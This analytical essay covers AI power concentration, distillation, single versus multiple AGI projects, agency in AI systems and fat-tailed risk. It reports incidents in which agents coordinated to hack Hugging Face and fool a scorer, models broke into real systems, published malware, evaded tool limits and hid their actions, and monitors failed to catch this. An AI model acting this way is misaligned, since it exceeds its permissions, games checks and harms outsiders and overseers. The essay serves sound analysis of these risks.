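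Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

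The June order shows that the government can act quickly when few companies hold the best models. But taking a model away from customers does not necessarily stop its developer from using it for AI research, where the AI Futures Project expects the main danger to arise. A government also cannot recall published weights, so the order would not have stopped downloaded copies from running if Anthropic had published its two models.

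### How capability spreads

Published methods let later developers avoid much of the original research. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Most developers release less, and none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Other people can run and alter those models, but they would have trouble training new ones the same way.

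Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the developer can also obtain the reasoning behind each answer, its model can learn the intermediate steps too.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They allegedly used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions,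 shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", though it can supply only a small share of the training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion extracted tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. A small set of excellent worked answers may still improve a model much more than its share of the data suggests, especially in teaching it to reason. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, claims more modestly in Just Security that such theft is part of the reason for China's rapid progress. That is easier to believe, since the companies also employ capable researchers and publish methods that others use.

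Distillation helps a follower catch up much more than take the lead, because the follower needs a better model to copy. The follower also needs access to that model. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company could also prevent distillation of its strongest model by never releasing it.

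Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model, even if the developer has kept it private, and someone who steals the methods can use them to train the next one. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Matching a capability also gets cheaper every year, which helps every latecomer, whether it steals, copies or does its own research.

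### What keeps the frontier small

Capital and chips limit how many companies can stay at the frontier, since few can match the nearly $10 billion a quarter that Anthropic spends on compute, according to You.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese news item. He expects the two companies to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. He also expects new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so recent additions would soon provide more compute than everything installed before them. But half of the new chips and a smaller share of the old ones would still be less than half of the total, so the two companies' share of new capacity would have to keep rising in 2028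 for the forecast to come true.

Leading developers could pull further ahead of everyone else by keeping models unreleased, even if the number of developers stayed the same. Customers can't use an unreleased model and rivals can't distil it, but its owner can use it to help build the next generation. A company doesn't need permission to withhold a model, and if it is short of chips, it may decide to use them for its own research rather than to serve customers.

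### One project or several

Some people propose merging all Western AGI development into a single project under government supervision. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, ask what would change if the United States either merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They find the overall effect very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

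A merger would end the race between American companies, but regulation could also slow that race. Some competition is useful because rivals examine each other's systems and may compete to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has time to pause, and at the end of 2025, pooling the five developers' compute would have given one project about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would cancel some of that gain. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. It would also be politically difficult to stop a project that Washington had justified as a way to beat China.

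A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more attractive target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think merging projects would do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China. The government could also require strong security from several companies, though it might struggle to check that they complied.

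Paul Christiano warned that a rival could steal a developer's work while the developer slowed down for safety. This warning applies however many projects there are. If a developer with a six-month lead found its newest system deceiving its testers, it could spend most of that lead investigating, unless someone had stolen the weights. Christiano told Patel that the risk of theft is part of why slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be "very costly and painful."

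Davidson and Hadshar mention an argument against improving security. If China could easily steal whatever America built, America would gain less by building it first and would have less reason to race. That is true of a perfectly rational government that knows how weak its security is. But a government that wrongly believes its lead is safe would race anyway, and easy theft would also arm criminals, so Christiano's advice to improve security first holds up better in practice.

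The best argument for having several projects is that a single one would make it easier for the people in charge to abuse their power. If one project had the only advanced AI, few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. Its leaders could more easily make the system secretly loyal to themselves, and they would have no commercial need to share its abilities with others. The project would also be close to the government, where a single president could supervise or misuse it. Davidson and Hadshar fear that this could lead to a coup and, if growth were explosive enough, a permanent dictatorship.

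A well-designed single project might avoid some of this. It could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from funding political campaigns. But such limits would depend on policy, and a project with enough power could ignore them. Competing companies, by contrast, sell access because they would otherwise lose business.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that a single project is not inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue equally and both make a profit. To prevent a leader from pulling too far ahead, they suggest requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If effective compute grows fourteenfold a year, those models would be about ten and a half months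 behind the leader's best. Today's open models are less far behind than that, so the rule would matter only if the leader's advantage grew.

### Counting independent chances of disaster

The best argument for a single project comes from a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's analysis, who compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others are disastrous. More projects mean more draws. The commenter also thinks attack is easier than defence, so one disastrous system would do more harm than one safe system could prevent.

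If *n* developers each have an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If twenty developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. That is higher than the 5% risk from a single developer who is five times as reckless. With five developers at 1% each, the number of leading developers today, the risk is 4.9%, almost the same as from the single developer.

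The formula is correct only if the developers' risks are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar training methods. If all twenty used a method with the same hidden flaw, and this were the only source of danger, either all of them would fail or none would. The total risk would then be 1%, and twenty developers would be safer than a single developer with a 5% risk.

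A mix of shared and separate risks is more realistic. If *s* is the yearly chance of a shared failure and *q* is each developer's separate yearly risk, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^n for *n* developers. If *s* and *q* are both about 0.5%, each developer's overall risk is still 1%, and the total for twenty developers is 10%.

But competition can raise the total risk. If racing made all twenty developers cut corners and doubled each one's risk, the total would be 33%, assuming their failures were independent.

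| Developers | Risk for each | How the risks are related | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | Independent | 18% |
| 20 | 1% | About half from a shared cause | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | Entirely from a shared cause | 1% |
| 20 | 2% | Independent, and raised by racing | 33% |
| 5 | 1% | Independent | 4.9% |
| 1 | 5% | Single project | 5% |

None of these figures includes the chance that a single project's leaders seize power. If that risk were separate from the 5%, it would have to be about 14% a year to make the single project as dangerous as twenty independent developers, but only a little over 5% a year if the twenty had half their risk in common. People who disagree about whether one project is safer than several may therefore disagree about how likely a coup is, or about how similar the developers' mistakes would be.

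Davidson replied to the commenter that one careful project might save the rest by finding a reliable alignment method, showing convincingly that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, or proving that a safe approach can also be profitable. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors and saw no sign that they were competing to be safer.

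Davidson thinks the benefit of one good project outweighs the danger of one bad one now and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of destroying civilisation. His optimism is most reasonable for evidence of danger, which a company can publish without revealing its methods. It is less reasonable for alignment techniques, which may be commercially valuable, and for misuse of published weights, because a careful developer can't make criminals follow its example.

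The risk also accumulates over time. If the annual risks stayed constant for a decade, twenty independent developers would have an 87% chance of causing at least one disaster between them, and the single developer would have a 40% chance. Neither is acceptable, so a single project would be a reasonable choice only if it used its freedom from competition to reduce its own risk quickly.

### Remedies that cause the opposite problem

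In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing the concentration of power. Keeping models and research secret makes misuse harder but leaves more power with the few people who have access. Wider access reduces their power but gives criminals better tools.

In one of Barak's scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models to keep them from terrorists, which leaves the best systems with the developers and the security services. Rumours spread about what those systems can do. China abandons open models and begins a secret programme, and the two governments enter an arms race. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike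 first.

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and could give a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on models as a way to allow time for better vaccines, early detection and screening of synthetic DNA orders. He also wants legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own so they can keep watch on the government.

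Barak argues for wide access, which would benefit his employer because it sells access, but the distinction between threats is sound. A hospital can defend itself with the same model its attacker uses, whereas a vaccine factory takes time to build even with excellent advice. The Firefox result is a reason to worry about the short term, because the attacker needed only $1,000 and a user who had not yet received the update.

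Some measures avoid the trade-off. Better security keeps spies from stealing a model's weights without stopping customers from using the model. An outside auditor at each company adds a check on its leaders without helping criminals. Barak was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified pause includes full transparency about research and wide diffusion of AI. But he warns that a pause could protect the leading companies from new competitors, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty preserved the advantage of countries that already had the weapons.

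### Signs of which way control is moving

If companies disclosed when they first used each model internally, outsiders could measure how far public and open-weight models lag behind the best internal models. If that lag grew in both months and capability, it would mean control was becoming more concentrated. If it shrank for several release cycles, more actors would be reaching the frontier, and a policy of regulating five companies would have less time to work.

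American companies' attempts to block distillation will test how much Chinese companies rely on it. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, their models should fall further behind within a generation or two of effective blocking. If their lag stays near three months despite effective blocking, their own research matters more than the advisory suggests, and protecting American models from distillation would do little to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

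The share of new chips that the two largest developers use is the figure to watch for compute. A rise well above half would support Dylan Patel's forecast. An order that covered a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release would be the important change in government control. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A serious attack with a downloaded model could reopen that debate, though a ban would not remove the copies that people already had.

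## Whether dangerous systems will pursue goals on their own

A handful of companies may own the best AI systems, but they control those systems only if the systems do what they are told. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. People disagree about how much agency those agents had. Some see the attack as an early case of machines pursuing their own aims, and others see a badly designed test. In this section, a system has a goal if it tends to bring about the same outcome in varied circumstances, whether or not it feels anything.

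### Degrees of agency

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents on four scales. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity is how complicated an aim it can handle, including aims it must break into smaller ones. Generality is the range of roles and tasks in which it works. A self-driving car rates high for autonomy and low for generality, while a chatbot that only answers questions rates low for autonomy and high for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an agent combining complex goals with generality can do more valuable work and may replace people in some jobs, so companies have a commercial reason to raise both.

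Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Drexler's superintelligent translator would have almost no autonomy, so Aguirre could accept it.

Agency depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. If someone connects a chatbot to a web browser, a payment card and a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step, its autonomy and efficacy rise without any change in its weights. A regulator who had certified the chatbot as a tool would know little about how much agency a customer could give it.

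### The economic case for agents

One proposal for avoiding a takeover is to build only "tool AI", which answers questions and leaves every action to people. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. An agent that makes one decision each second would finish a job of 1,000 decisions in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each decision, the job takes more than eight hours. Claude's sessions at Anthropic already spend most of their time waiting for people, so Anthropic can see what it would gain if Claude asked less often.

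Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and which part of a problem needs more computing, whereas a tool is limited to what people give it. This advantage is less certain, because language models got much of their ability from imitation, which requires no action in the world. But a developer can train a powerful predictor and then turn it into an agent, which is roughly how today's agents came about.

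Even a tool that only gives advice might lead its users to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it do the work itself. Even if the owner refuses, a competitor given the same advice may follow it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that economic pressure favours goal-directed behaviour but doubts that it favours the dangerous kind. A business wants a system it can give an objective to, but not one that pursues the objective by every available means, because any small mistake in stating the objective would then cause expensive trouble. Employers often prefer staff who reliably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market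 to favour a moderate level of agency, though probably more than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on outsiders.

Grace is probably right about what customers want. Whether developers can deliver it depends on what their training produces.

### What training on long tasks rewards

*Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that developers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that training that makes systems more effective also tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

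A calculation shows why long tasks would have this effect. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each with a 5% chance of running into an obstacle. A system that stops at the first obstacle finishes 8% of its projects, while one that gets round 90% of obstacles finishes 78%. Training that rewards finished projects will therefore strongly favour the second system. If the grader looks only at the finished result, this training rewards getting round rules and missing permissions as well as crashed programs.

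In 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to a bundle of reflexes than a planner, and said she didn't know what it would naturally produce. Agents now plan and carry out work for days, so that guess is out of date. But working persistently on one task doesn't show that a system has any goal after the task ends.

### Coherence arguments

Some writers have a more abstract reason to expect lasting goals. Suppose a system prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has its apple back and is three cents poorer, and a trader could repeat this until its money ran out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency behaves as if maximising a single quantity:

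expected utility of an action = Σ p(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome given the action, and *u* is how highly the chooser ranks that outcome. According to the coherence argument, a capable system will notice that inconsistent preferences cause it losses and will correct those preferences, so it will increasingly resemble a maximiser. For most choices of *u*, a maximiser does better if it has more resources and if nobody can switch it off, which puts it in conflict with people.

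Grace replies that no physical system can do the calculation in full, so every real agent, including every human, is at best a "pseudo-agent". She describes a spectrum from a thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature. Many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end. A household robot made of a vast number of if-then responses could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. A system that did try to correct itself might not become consistent either, because repairing one pair of preferences can create a new conflict elsewhere.

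The theorem also places no limits on what *u* can be. A system could be perfectly consistent and still rank obeying its instructions highest, or rank only what happens in the next hour. We can therefore infer little from coherence about whether a system will seek power unless we already know what it is pursuing.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slight change to the argument removes them. Here, that change would be to drop the assumption that the agent is coherent. An agent that went to any length to complete a single task could do great damage during that task even if its preferences were incoherent. This version is easier to defend than the original, and it relies on the economic and training arguments, which are stronger.

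### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks developers should stop trying to build ever more capable agents. He and several colleagues proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities instead of settling on one theory. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a true statement. Its training would not reward it for pleasing people or changing anything in the world.

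Gwern objects that a company that used only Scientist AI would have to employ people to act on its answers, and that a rival with agents would overtake it. Bengio and his colleagues reply that Scientist AI could be useful without replacing agents. It could act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability were too high. It could also help researchers work out whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

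This reply makes the proposal more practical, but it is also a concession that agents will exist, so their safety would depend on how good the guardrail is. The threshold would have to be very strict. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so research agents took 1,000 actions a day and the guardrail blocked only actions with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, it could let through as many as 30 harmful actions a day. A guardrail as large as the agent it checked might also double the cost of running the agent, and a careless competitor could save money by leaving it out. Bengio's answer to the competitive objection therefore works only if the law or customers require guardrails.

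### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is the most detailed evidence of what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended them to work in isolation. Faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

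The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They thought a scorer would read the record of their work and reject these answers, so they tried to fool it. Some hoped to learn how the scorer worked from private data at Hugging Face. On 11 July, one agent found a way into the company's systems. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack, and the total reached about 700. In fact, OpenAI wasn't checking how agents got their answers, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

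METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 were seeking a way to help other agents. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. Understanding the scorer seems to have mattered more than stealing answers, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

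The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the target was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, but one agent declined to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative, even though the group was breaking into a company at the time. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that tried.

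Many companies hope to use AI to watch over AI, but they have to explain why hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack saw others misbehaving and either joined in or kept quiet. The attack also shows how a faulty test can endanger outsiders. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched used the board, and those usually had impossible tasks, so the 90% figure describes agents that were already collaborating to cheat. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents in the experiment, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR acknowledged that it would have had difficulty telling whether the analysis was deceptive.

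### Single agents on real systems

Anthropic's incidents involved single agents, so they help to separate what an agent does alone from the effect of being in a group. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository that programmers use, and 15 systems installed it.

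Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identified two faults, "biased reasoning" in favour of continuing and "recklessness" in completing the task. It found no evidence of goals beyond the task, coordination between agents or attempts to escape oversight. An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going.

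One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Bengio's guardrail is meant to avoid this mistake by treating an agent's statement only as something the agent said and weighing it against other evidence. Nobody has demonstrated such a guardrail on an agent as capable as Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour in more ordinary settings. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government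 websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching a description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published two weeks later, covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a hidden connection can't be the whole explanation. The models in these cases didn't have a large group of other agents encouraging them, which suggests that the tendency to get round obstacles came first and the message board at OpenAI amplified it.

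### What METR found across four companies

Similar behaviour had appeared at other developers before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what they had done. The cases came from companies' reports and METR's own tests, so the total doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

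METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents in July don't quite fit the definition, because they were working in runs the company had started, but they organised without permission for days.

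METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

### A lasting goal or a better score

An agent pursuing a score should stop once it has the score or the test ends, whereas one with a lasting goal should keep gathering access and influence between tasks, and should hide from the people who could stop it as well as from the program that scores its work. Most of the evidence fits the pursuit of a score. OpenAI's agents sought to understand the scorer. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions, but the purpose was to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade humans.

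A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggests that the systems were just trying very hard to finish a task, and that communicating, concealing information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. But some agents also gave up their own chances to help others. One agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Another, running out of budget, passed its notes and projects to a newcomer with the same task. Neither act would have benefited an agent that valued only its own score.

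Training might explain this behaviour even if the agents had no lasting goal. They were mostly copies of a few models, and a habit of helping others with a shared problem could have carried over from other work. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. Whatever the cause, a group whose members make sacrifices for one another is harder to contain than the same number of agents each working for its own score, because the project can continue after a member is switched off.

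The attack partly supports Grace's view, because an agent vetoed the email, which a maximiser would have allowed if it improved the odds of success. But OpenAI's agents constantly looked for new routes to their objective, which Grace's household robot would never do. The agents seem to fall somewhere between her reflex machine and the maximiser that coherence arguments predict, and they may be close enough to the maximiser to be dangerous.

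A short-term goal is also less reassuring when the task is long. In under a week, agents seeking a score had acquired stolen credentials, outside computing power and hundreds of collaborators. As the time horizons of AI systems grow, companies will assign work that lasts for months. Access, allies and freedom from interruption would be useful to an agent told to run a research programme for a year, and throughout that year it would be hard to distinguish from an agent with a lasting goal.

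None of this shows that an agent like Agent-4 in AI 2027, which works to shape its successors, already exists. In simulations, Anthropic has found models protecting other models and steering human colleagues against their users' instructions, but METR gave such staged demonstrations little weight. We also can't rule out hidden goals just because agents don't mention them. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. METR found that models still need to reason in words to do hard tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because a complicated secret plan would probably leave traces in that reasoning.

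### Experiments that could tell them apart

OpenAI could rerun the July test and truthfully tell the agents that nobody checks how they get their answers. Agents that only want a score should submit their answers and stop. If they kept breaking into other systems, short-sightedness would no longer explain the attack. OpenAI could also give agents spare time after they finish a task and see whether they use it to acquire access they don't need.

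Another test is whether better training removes the behaviour in situations the developers did not prepare for. In Anthropic's recreation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, though it couldn't identify a single root cause. The fall to 30% supports Grace's expectation that developers can moderate agency when it causes trouble. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better or worse on a real network. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular parts of training cause misconduct, and its own investigation of Anthropic's incidents could provide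 some evidence.

Settling the dispute over tools requires a direct comparison with agents. In Epoch AI's test, agents tried to match a human training method. Researchers could give the same problem and budget to a team of people using a non-agentic system like Bengio's. If that team did as well as the best agents in about the same time, companies would have much less reason to accept the risks of using agents in research, and a rule against using them would be easier to enforce.

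A tool AI has a better chance of competing with agents in research than Gwern's argument suggests. When an experiment takes a day to run, half an hour of human approval adds only about 2% to the time. Work that needs thousands of quick decisions, such as defending a network against an attack, would be much harder for a team that had to approve each one.

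## How extreme the outcomes could be

Every AI accident to date, including the attack on Hugging Face, has fallen far short of a catastrophe. How reassuring that is depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger. If a disaster ten times as bad is a million times less likely, the worst cases hardly affect the average damage. If it is only ten times less likely, rare large disasters do as much damage in the long run as common small ones.

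### Thin and fat tails

Human height has a thin tail. Nobody has ever been twice as tall as the average adult, so adding a giant to a full stadium would barely change the average height there. Wealth has a fat tail, so adding the richest person in the world would make the average wealth in the stadium many times higher.

The usual formula for a fat tail is a power law. If *X* is the loss from an accident, and no loss is smaller than a minimum *m*, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is

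P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

The smaller the exponent *a*, the fatter the tail. Suppose *a* is 1.2 and *m* is 1, where one unit might be a million dollars. The average loss per accident is *am*/(*a* − 1), or 6, and the chance that an accident causes a loss above 1,000 is about 0.00025, or one in 4,000. An exponential distribution with the same average has a thin tail and puts that chance below 10⁻⁷², so anyone who assumed it would treat such a loss as impossible.

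Those rare losses make up a quarter of the average loss, yet someone who had studied fifty accidents would almost certainly not have seen one. Half the accidents in the record would have caused losses below 1.8. A short record therefore tends to make a fat-tailed danger look milder than it is.

When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. With *a* equal to 1, losses between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 to the average. Losses between 10 and 100 are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also add 2.3, as does every later range. The ranges never end, so the total has no limit. If *a* is below 1, each range adds more than the one before. With *a* at 1.2, each range adds 37% less than the one before, so the average is finite, at 6.

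### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that uncertainty about a process can give our predictions a fat tail even when the process itself has a thin one. He assumes that growth in living standards follows a bell curve. If we knew how wide the curve was, we could safely ignore the extremes. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width may be larger than they suggest. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution whose tail follows a power law. More data makes this tail thinner, but it remains fat with any finite number of observations.

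Weitzman then adds the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. As disasters get worse, their probability falls as a power law, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the power-law decline, so the expected value of saving a little for the future is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give an answer when the expected value is infinite.

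Weitzman knew that limiting the possible loss would remove the infinity, and he set a limit based on how much a society would pay to avoid its own destruction. The answer then depends on the limit. If a society values its survival at 1,000 times its annual consumption, Weitzman's formula implies it should give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of destruction. If it values its survival at 100 times its annual consumption, the formula gives 33%, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two valuations.

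In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus shows that a simplified version of the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He fitted a power law to large falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got an exponent of about 4.2. Even with an exponent of 3, which would mean a fatter tail, the theorem would require more aversion to risk than economists normally observe. He also found the assumption about extreme poverty absurd, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of minus one million.

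Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that a limit on one variable, such as temperature, does not limit the loss of welfare, which could be as large as the value of civilisation. Later tests have not settled the matter. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of three models did not support the theorem, while the third did if it gave enough weight to the future.

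Nordhaus is right about the infinity, which comes from an assumption about near-zero consumption that hardly anyone would accept once they saw what it implied. His data on national output are less convincing, because a ruined country can get trade and aid from countries that escaped, which a ruined world could not. Weitzman is still right on the practical point that when nobody understands how bad a disaster could get, the recommended policy can depend mostly on numbers that nobody has measured.

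### What extinction does to the distribution

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of dangers whose worst case might rival that of climate change, though his intuition was that climate change was more pressing. AI fits his theory in one respect, since we have little experience of advanced systems and no good theory of how they will behave. But an AI disaster can't kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive, so the expected number of deaths is finite, and the probability that everyone dies matters most.

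Suppose AI accidents kill at least 1,000 people each and follow a power law with exponent *a* = 1.2. The average accident kills about 6,000 people, and roughly one in 190 million kills everyone. Suppose each accident also has a 1% chance of leading to a takeover that leaves no survivors. The average rises to 80 million deaths, nearly all from that 1%, and the exponent makes no practical difference to it. Takeover could concentrate probability on extinction in this way because a system that controlled the world would have no reason to stop after killing half the population. The record of smaller accidents could not reveal this added risk, because a different process causes it.

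The distribution may have two peaks, one at each extreme, very good and very bad. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) observes that the futures in which AI greatly raises living standards are also those in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence. Both endings of the AI 2027 scenario are futures of this kind. If outcomes do cluster at the extremes, a forecast of the average outcome would describe an unlikely future.

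A large upside makes delay expensive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as

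(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow.

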